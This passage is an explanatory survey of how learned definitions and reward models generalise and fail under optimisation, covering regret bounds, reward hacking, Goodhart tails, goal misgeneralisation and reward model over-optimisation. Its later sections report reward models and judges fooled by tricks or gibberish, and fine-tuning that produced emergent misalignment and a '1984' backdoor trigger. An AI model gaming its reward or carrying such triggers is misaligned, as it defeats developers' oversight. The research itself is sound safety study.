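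If people have labelled $m$ of $N$ possible cases, $2^{N-m}$ definitions agree with every label. With 20 cases and 10 labels, that is $2^{10}$, or 1,024 definitions. Each further label halves the number, so only one definition is left when people have labelled all 20 cases.

*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, applies this to choosing good days for tennis. A day has one of three kinds of sky, and it is warm or cold, humid or not, and windy or not. That makes 24 possible days and $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, ways to define which of them are good. A learner that gives all these definitions equal weight can't generalise, because exactly half of the definitions that fit the days it has seen will count any unseen day as good. It therefore has to see all 24 days.

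A learner that considers only simple rules does much better. If a rule can only require particular values for some attributes and ignore the rest, there are 108 rules, plus one that rejects every day. If each example halves the number of candidates, seven could be enough to find the right rule. But no such rule can express "play when it is sunny or warm", so the learner will never find that rule if it is what people want.

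The numbers are much larger for pictures. A 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65,536}$ possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. *Magical Categories* points out that there are then $2^{2^{65,536}}$ ways to divide these images into smiles and everything else. A million labelled photographs reduce the exponent $2^{65,536}$ by only a million, which hardly changes it. What a network learns therefore depends almost entirely on its inductive bias, which rules out or disfavours nearly every definition before training starts.

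Trained networks classify new photographs well, so their bias must often suit the task. Learning theory can give a guarantee if the right rule is one of $K$ candidates and the labelled cases are random draws from the same source as the new ones. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction $e$ of cases passes $m$ random checks with probability at most $(1-e)^m$, so the chance that any such rule passes them all is at most $K(1-e)^m$. For the 109 tennis rules, 100 random days and $e = 0.1$, this bound is about 0.003, so any rule that fits all 100 days is almost certainly right at least nine times in ten.

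This guarantee limits how often the definition is wrong, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. That condition may not hold when an optimiser chooses the cases.

### What search adds

A hypothetical definition scores options from 0 to 100. An optimiser can reach 1,000,000 options, of which 1,000 already exist. The definition scores them all correctly except for 100 that do not yet exist, which it overrates. An option picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of those 100.

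Suppose the best accurately scored option is worth 95, and one of the overrated options is worth nothing but scores 99. An optimiser that takes the highest-scoring option will always pick the worthless one, with a regret of 95, and the other 99 errors do not affect the result.

Whether this happens depends on two numbers: $h$, the highest score of any correctly scored option, and $w$, the highest score of any overrated one. If $w$ is greater than $h$, the optimiser chooses an overrated option. If $h$ is greater than $w$, it chooses the option that really is best, because every overrated option is worth less than its own score and so less than $h$. A definition could overrate half a million options and do no harm, as long as none of them reached the top. (If the definition also underrates some options, the optimiser may miss a better one, but it still gets what the score promised.)

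A weaker search fails less often. Suppose all 100 overrated options outscore every accurately rated one, and the optimiser samples $n$ options at random and keeps the highest-scoring one. It chooses wrongly whenever its sample includes at least one of the 100, which happens with probability about $1 - (1 - n/1{,}000{,}000)^{100}$.

| Options examined | Chance of choosing a wrong one |
| --- | --- |
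| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.997% |

The same formula applies to an inspector. Even if the 1,000 checked cases had been a random sample of all reachable options, which actual cases rarely are, the inspector would have had a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault in this definition. To be nearly sure of catching an error by random checks, the inspector has to look at about as many options as the optimiser will. Some proposals, such as quantilizers, instead limit the search by picking at random among high-scoring options.

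### Errors bounded on every reachable option

There is a simple guarantee that holds however hard the optimiser searches. Suppose that an option's score $D(x)$ and its true value $C(x)$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every reachable option. Let $d$ be the option with the highest score and $c$ the option with the highest true value. The regret is

$$C(c) - C(d) = [C(c) - D(c)] + [D(c) - D(d)] + [D(d) - C(d)].$$

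The middle bracket is zero or negative because $d$ has the highest score. Each of the other two is at most $\varepsilon$, so the optimiser loses at most $2\varepsilon$.

The bound can't be improved. If an option worth 60 scores 55 and one worth 50 scores 55.001, each score is off by about 5, and the optimiser picks the second option and loses 10.

The proof uses the error at only two options, $c$ and $d$. A definition can be very wrong about all the others, provided it doesn't overrate the option it selects or underrate the best one. But nobody knows in advance which options these are, so in practice the bound must cover every option.

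The formula fails if the error is bounded only on the actual cases. In the million-option example, the error on those cases is zero, so the formula would give a regret bound of zero, but the optimiser loses 95. The formula also fails if it uses the average error. If each of the hundred overrated options is worthless and scores at most 99, the average error over the million options is under 0.01 points, and doubling it would put the maximum loss at 0.02.

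*MMLA* (2026), a paper on an architecture for learning systems, divides $\varepsilon$ into three parts: the difference between the situation people studied and the one the system acts in, the evaluator's mistakes, and the mistakes of a model that predicts the evaluator. The loss is then at most twice their sum. The paper cautions that the theorem can't certify anything without valid bounds on all three in the situation that matters. A thermometer might come with such a bound, since engineers can test it over its whole working range, but a reward model for text doesn't, because there are far too many possible texts to check.

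### Low average error

Developers usually measure a reward model by its average error on held-out examples. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) asked how large the regret of a policy trained to maximise the model's score could be for a given average error. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation.

In a fixed environment, a low enough average error provably guarantees low regret, as long as the training data give every situation and action some chance of appearing. But for any error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that average error and still lead to a very bad policy.

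Looking at the error on single options shows that these two results are consistent. If every option has probability at least $p$ in the data and the average error is $\delta$, no single error can exceed $\delta/p$, so the regret is at most $2\delta/p$. With a million equally likely options, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 2 points requires an average error of at most one millionth of a point. No one measures the error of reward models that finely, and for text the smallest probability is far below one in a million. Fluri and colleagues showed that similar problems persist when training also penalises the system for moving away from its starting behaviour.

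The standard error bounds for reward models have the same limitation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a bound that assumes training examples and later cases come from the same distribution, then extends it by giving some examples more weight. This reweighting can correct for answers that were rare in the data, but it can't do much about answers that were absent.

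A better learning method doesn't remove the problem in general. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) considers a learner that has to choose from a set $\mathcal{F}$ of reward functions, none of which is exactly right. However it learns, some possible true reward forces a regret of order

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon} + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\mathcal{F}|}{N}}$$

with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero. Here $N$ is the number of examples, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $\varepsilon$ the error of the best available approximation, and $C$ a measure of how poorly the data cover what a policy might do (so $C$ isn't the intended concept here). More data reduce the part that contains $N$ but not $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, and if coverage is a hundred times worse, that part is ten times larger. This is a worst case over possible true rewards, and a learner whose bias suits human values could do better. Nobody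 has shown how to verify that it does.

### Scores that never rank two policies the wrong way round

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the idea of a score that is incomplete but never misleading. A score and a true reward are hackable if, for some pair of policies, one policy has the higher expected score and the other has the higher expected true reward. Otherwise they are unhackable.

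Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Score for each | Can the score mislead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, though they are worth 2.5 and it is worth 3 |

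Leaving out the kitchen is harmless when each scored room is worth as much as the kitchen, and ignoring small differences between rooms is also harmless. Both are true because the robot has only eight combinations to choose from.

The harmless cases disappear if the agent can also act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable pair of rewards must then rank all policies in the same order, unless one of the rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. This is because expected reward is linear, so a policy that flips a coin between two others has the average of their expected rewards.

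Suppose three outcomes have true values of 0, 40 and 100 and scores of 0, 60 and 100. The score puts them in the right order. A coin flip between the worst and best outcomes has an expected true value of 50 and an expected score of 50, so the score ranks the middle outcome above the coin flip even though its true value is lower. Such a lottery exists whenever the two scales space the outcomes differently.

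Scores can still put policies in the wrong order when all of them are nearly the best. A policy with a 98 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 2 per cent chance of the middle one scores 99.2 and is worth 98.8. A policy with a 99 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 1 per cent chance of the worst scores 99 and is worth 99. The first policy scores higher but is worth less, though by only 0.2 points.

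In this example, an optimiser that reaches the top score also gets the best outcome, with zero regret. Hackability means only that *some* change of policy could raise the score and lower the true value. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that it is "far from a guarantee of hacking". It also counts cases where a complicated, improbable policy has a low score and high true value, even though an optimiser would be unlikely to find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from scores unrelated to the goal, and should say how low the true reward has to fall to count as reward hacking.

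Language models largely meet the theorem's assumptions. They sample words from probabilities that training adjusts in small steps, and a length limit makes the number of possible texts finite. So a learned reward that isn't an exact match is almost certainly hackable in this sense, though the theorem gives no estimate of the damage.

Skalse and colleagues had a more hopeful theorem for finite sets of policies, which says that some unhackable score always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. As stated, the theorem requires only two policies that behave differently. That can't be right, because with exactly two policies, any score that isn't constant ranks them either as the true reward does or in reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state)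 must not all lie on one line. It also extends the theory to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, where the impossibility result has a counterpart but the hopeful theorem does not.

### Valued things that the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied how bad the outcome can get when a score omits something people value. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes and people always want more of each, but the score depends on fewer than $L$ of them. A resource constraint forces trade-offs, and a robot keeps changing the world until its score is as high as possible.

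One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With invented starting values, optimisation could go like this:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True value |
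| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers would see the score and the true value rise together until the score reached 10. After that, the robot would take resources from things that people by then valued more at the margin. The true value would fall by 1.9 points while the score rose by its last 0.1 points.

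In this table the loss is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ form a compact set.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, a robot that fully optimises any fixed, incomplete score ends up below any chosen level of true value.

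Two attributes are enough to show this. Let the true value be $a + b$, the constraint be $e^a + e^b \le 2$, and the score be $a$ alone. The world starts at $a = b = 0$. Since $e^b$ is always positive, $a$ can never reach $\ln 2$, about 0.69, but it can get closer as $b$ falls, so the robot lowers $b$ as far as it can. The true value ends at about −9.3 if $b$ can fall to −10, and at about −999.3 if $b$ can fall to −1,000. In both cases, the score rises by less than 0.7.

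Recommender systems plausibly face limited resources, since users have limited attention. The other assumptions fit less well. Companies revise their metrics, and no real system optimises completely. A reward model trained on human judgements also rarely gives an attribute zero weight. If it gives well-being a small weight, the theorem doesn't apply, but well-being may still fall a long way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss disappears if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, but this requires identifying those attributes.

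A score can also mislead by rewarding something people want only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must spend a long time elsewhere for each visit to a state with a large reward. A mistaken score also gives a small reward for waiting in a useful state along the way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real goal gives a reward of 1,000 and the agent can reach it once every 100 steps, an average of 10 per step. If the score gives 50 per step for waiting, the agent waits forever and never reaches the goal.

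The $2\varepsilon$ bound still holds here. The error is up to 50 per step, so the bound allows a loss of 100 per step, but the agent could never have earned more than 10 per step on average. The error has to be compared with the average reward the agent can achieve, even though it is small relative to a single reward of 1,000.

### Goodhart's law and the tails of the error

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from a 1997 article on university audits: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The recommender is one example, because raising its score uses up resources that other valued things need. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay that preceded a formal paper, considers a milder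 case, in which the measure is the true value plus an independent error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes this as $U = V + X$, where $U$ is the score, $V$ the true value and $X$ the error. The effect of strong selection depends on the tails of $X$, which describe how quickly large errors become rare. A tail is light if the probability of an error above $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Human heights have light tails and city sizes have heavy ones.

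To compare them, let $V$ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the error follow either a bell curve with variance 3 or Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which also has variance 3 but heavier tails. The table shows the calculated average true value of options at each score.

| Score | Average true value, light-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
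| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

With light-tailed error, a quarter of any score reflects true value, on average. With heavy-tailed error, selecting for high scores helps at first, but higher scores then increasingly reflect large errors. High scores are also much more common with heavy-tailed error, where about one option in 900 scores above 10, compared with one in 3.5 million when the error is light-tailed. The hundred overrated options in the million resemble the heavy-tailed case because their errors are also rare and large.

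El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds the benign case from their results, in which the true value has a heavier tail than the error and optimising the score remains useful. This is realistic for some goals. For example, if a few medicines are thousands of times better than the rest, an extreme score may well indicate an extremely good medicine.

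Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean only that the true value falls back to what the system would have achieved without any optimisation, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model it can fall without limit.

Developers who train chatbots on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance by the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

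where $Q(x)$ and $P(x)$ are the probabilities of answer $x$ before and after training. Kwa and colleagues proved that this doesn't protect against heavy-tailed error. Suppose the scores follow the heavy-tailed curve above. About one answer in 900,000 scores over 100, and those answers average 150. If the chatbot gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, its average score rises by 1.5, at a cost of about 0.08 in KL divergence. Giving answers that score over 10,000 just once in 10,000 times produces the same rise for about 0.002. The cost can be as close to zero as one likes, while the average true value barely moves. With bell-curve scores of the same variance, a rise of 1.5 always costs at least 0.375.

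Kwa and colleagues prove that such a policy exists, but note that training may not find it. By contrast, they prove that when error and value are independent and both have light tails, relaxing the penalty enough makes the true value as high as one likes, provided it has no upper limit.

They also looked at the tails of the score distributions of two openly available reward models. The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 chatbot-written texts scores that roughly followed a bell curve, with an average of about 0.33. A direct search for high-scoring text found one that scored 2.24, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using that text 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot's original behaviour. This is fair evidence that the error was light-tailed, but the search covered very few of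 the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts.

A model that can receive only finitely many texts has a highest score, so its scores can't have a heavy tail, though they may behave as if they did over the range that matters. Designers can also impose a maximum. A test suite already has a maximum score, which rules out enormous errors, but the program that stores all fifty answers still gets full marks. Imposing a maximum can also distort a goal. For example, a trading system with capped rewards no longer has an incentive to avoid very large losses.

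Independence is the assumption that real reward models are least likely to meet. An answer that flatters the reader, for example, may score highly *because* it is less honest. Kwa and colleagues show how easily the good result fails without independence, even when the error has light tails and averages zero at every true value. In their example, $V$ follows the same bell curve as before, and the error follows a bell curve with variance 4 when $V$ is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. A score of 10 then almost certainly comes from an ordinary option with a large positive error, because an option really worth 10 is far rarer. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value approaches 0 as the score rises. The limit should be 1, because options with $V$ near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score and eventually account for nearly all high scores. Either way, the average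 true value does not keep increasing with the score. They suspect that dependence of this kind explains why other researchers have measured over-optimisation in reward models whose errors look light-tailed.

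## Controlled experiments with learned definitions

The proofs show what could go wrong with a definition that fits every known case, but not what a trained network will learn. To find out, experimenters can build a small world in which they know the right verdict on every case, train a system on some of the cases, and test it on others.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents trained on some levels can play others. A program can generate any number of levels, but the coin is always at the far right, so completing them doesn't show whether an agent is heading for the coin or just heading right.

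In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game with a correct reward of 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. They then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles in the new levels, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Falling into a pit would have been a different kind of failure, because the agent would have lost its skills.

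The agents could also have been heading for the wall at the end of each level rather than simply going right, so Langosco and colleagues let an agent pass through it. The agent reached the wall in 114 trials and kept going right every time. A second network in the agent estimates future reward and guides the training of the network that chooses moves. Its estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to them. Training on one correct reward had therefore produced two networks that tracked different things, neither of which was the coin.

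An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50 per cent. The difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters.

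Armstrong and colleagues then tried an algorithm that explored 50 of the new levels without receiving reward. It produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and showed a person a picture of each. After the person chose the coin, the agent practised in the new levels and its success rate rose to 71.70 per cent. An agent that pursued both goals without asking anyone reached 65.42 per cent.

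The missing information was a single answer to a two-option question, though the algorithm had to find the question first. The result is hard to check because the company that reported it owns the algorithm. Unlike the standard agent, the improved agent had also practised in levels with moved coins, which may account for some of the gain.

### How many telling examples training needs

Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably if it was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and that more such levels helped further. Researchers at DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that the same remedy worked.

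But 2 per cent isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze games, varying the share of levels that separated the intended goal from an easier substitute. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of training levels. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10 per cent. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough.

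Rare examples have little effect on training. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner misses at most 1 per cent of the cheese, and training that stops slightly short of perfection can easily leave that loss in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can still count as good enough if the share of levels that distinguish it from the right goal is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

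The researchers also tried training methods in which a second program looks for levels with high regret and makes the agent practise on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these levels come up more often. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the versions they tested worked when only 1 per cent of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner. The most capable version, which could also edit levels and calculate the best possible result for each, worked in all three games even when only one in 100,000 of the original levels distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one.

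This search helps the designers by looking for counterexamples before the agent meets them in use. However, the editing version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests when it had to estimate the best possible result instead of calculating it. All the methods also relied on a correct reward in the unusual levels. That is easy to provide when the goal is cheese, but someone training a system to recognise happiness would need the right answer for each strange case the search found.

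### A guide that goes the wrong way

Experimenters move the coin on purpose, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar failure in an agent that other researchers had built for a different project. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed from game to game. It gained reward for visiting the next correct sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the correct order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow the bot and remember the route.

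Shah and colleagues replaced this bot with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it and kept losing reward, ending with far less than it would have got by moving at random. The agent's input included its past rewards, so it had the information to detect the problem. But whenever the bot was present in training, "follow the bot" and "visit the spheres in the right order" had led to the same behaviour, so training had never required the agent to respond to its rewards by abandoning the bot.

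The same team found a failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that had not been trained for the task. They gave it ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluates an expression. Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it often asked a needless question first, such as what the value of 6 was. The ten examples fitted both the intended rule, "ask for whatever you don't know", and another rule, "always ask something".

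A learned rule can also lie between the intended one and the obvious substitute. In another of their games, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always around, kept collecting too many shields in longer games after the monsters had gone. It still collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. An agent trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200, because its shorter games also included time without monsters.

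### How often agents learn the intended goal

These experiments don't show how often learned goals fail in general. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, and researchers have more reason to report failures, such as an agent running past a coin, than successes.

It can be unclear whether a failure arose because the model generalized badly from correct feedback or because the feedback was wrong. InstructGPT, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had seen mostly harmless questions in training and had learned to give an informative answer to anything. But OpenAI had told the people who judged its answers to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so they may have preferred answers like this one. If they did, the feedback covered such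 requests but was wrong about them, and the model learned what it was taught.

In other cases nobody has specified which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, and a person who had seen only yellow lines wouldn't know whether the colour or the shape mattered. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

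The most systematic study is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in sequence. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, running 100 games per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. The training rewards gave the agents no reason to have consistent preferences among these pairs.

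The agents had fairly consistent preferences anyway. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict which object in a new pair the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. Shape generally mattered more than colour, although the agent with the yellow gem had favoured colour. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when they earned no reward there. Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history, using a model with just ten internal variables to represent an agent with 4.8 million parameters. The model also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages of training when they fitted it only to agents with one.

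This is good evidence that inductive bias has a regular structure, at least in mazes with one kind of network. Each agent had only one training run, though the many combinations of goals partly make up for that. The study didn't measure whether agents generalised as people wanted, because there was no right choice between, say, a blue cross and a green ring. If similar predictions work for larger systems, engineers could find out which extension of their examples a system is likely to learn and add examples before deploying it.

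### Searching a learned score

In the games, the agents met whatever levels a generator produced. A reward model has to withstand a search for the answers it scores highest, so a low failure rate on new answers doesn't establish how well it will do under that search.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. The gold score was $C$ by stipulation, and the proxy score was $D$.

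They searched for answers with high proxy scores in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model wrote $n$ answers and they kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model to write answers with higher proxy scores. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called reward-model over-optimisation.

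Gao and colleagues measured how far the search had moved from the original language model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger $\alpha$ means larger gains at first, and a larger $\beta$ means the gains stop sooner. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

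For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the curve can be computed for specific values of $n$. The table uses invented constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Answers the proxy chooses from | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

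With these numbers, someone who stopped at 10 answers would get most of the benefit and see no sign of a problem. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to 60,000 and found that it still held. It may be unreliable far beyond that, and the last row of the table is only an extrapolation.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell because the search moved towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within that data, so the proxy would keep rewarding length even after extra length stopped helping. Independent bell-curve errors in the proxy can't explain the fall, since they would only slow the gold score's rise.

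Proxies did better when they were larger or trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. The usual penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

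The main limitation is that the gold model isn't a person. It has its own faults, and an answer that exploits them counts as a success. The gold and proxy models were also built the same way, so they may share mistakes that a person wouldn't make.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

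Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the benefit of more data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score achieved with any amount of search up to 8,192 answers per question. That peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent.

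For the smallest proxies, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact law is uncertain, but growth is slow under either. Aouad and colleagues' theory also implies that the KL divergence up to which search remains useful grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data allows only slightly more search. In their experiments, they only selected and reweighted answers that a model had already written. They didn't train a language model against the proxies or use human judges.

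### Recent tests of reward models and judges

More recently, *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and a matching one designed to exploit a reward model. The pairs cover 13 kinds of trick, and the paper reports severe failures on some of them. The tricks were supplied in the test set, so the result doesn't establish that a model would learn them during training.

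*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested this by training language models against process reward models, which score each step of reasoning instead of only the final answer. The trained models got nearly perfect scores, partly through changes in style, but the accuracy of their answers stopped improving. Scoring every step gives training more scores to raise, even though it might seem to leave less room for tricks than scoring only the answer.

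Language models that act as judges have similar weaknesses. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes earlier work in which structured gibberish disrupted the template of an automatic evaluation and earned even trivial models high scores. In 2025 other researchers found that empty characters and malformed text could mislead the models that check answers during reinforcement learning. A person would reject these inputs at once. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* also notes that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

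*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models on inputs designed to fool them, then used these models to train chatbots. The chatbots stayed closer to the original model than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and a language model acting as judge rated their answers better. This suggests that the reward models were harder to exploit. Because the judge was also a learned scorer, it would be good to have people check the answers.

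### Insecure code and old bird names

In the experiments so far, a system learned a goal or score and then applied it to cases of roughly the same kind. Training can also change how a model behaves in areas that seem unrelated to the examples, as Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The trained model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that claimed AI should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a chosen set of questions were harmful.

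In a control experiment, the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class, so the assistant has an innocent reason to supply the same kind of flawed code. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned.

The code in the two training sets doesn't differ in any important way, just as the creatures with hearts are the same animals as the creatures with kidneys. But several rules could have produced that code. "Write insecure code when asked for help with code" and "harm the people you are helping" both fit every example in the original training set, yet they lead to very different answers when someone asks for medical advice. In the control, "give people what they ask for" also fits, and the model was already following something like it. This plausibly explains why the control turned out differently, though the experiment doesn't prove that the model represents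 any of these rules.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the two training sets have the same outputs but different requests. The result suggests that changing the stated reason for a behaviour can change what a model learns from it. Inoculation prompting is a remedy based on this idea.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by Betley and several of the same colleagues, found that training on harmless examples can also change a model's behavior on other subjects. After training on outdated names for birds, a model began to behave in other conversations as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For instance, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The rules "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would" give the same name for every bird in the training set. The people who chose the birds might have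 had only the first rule in mind, but the second is a reasonable guess about why anyone would write that way.

Another experiment in the paper resembles Goodman's puzzle about "grue". The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, although this training had contained no examples of that behaviour. The rule "protect people, except in 1984" looks as artificial as "grue", and few people would think to test for it. It is much less artificial for a model that has read about the films, since the first one is set in 1984. What counts as a natural extension of some examples therefore depends on what else the learner knows.

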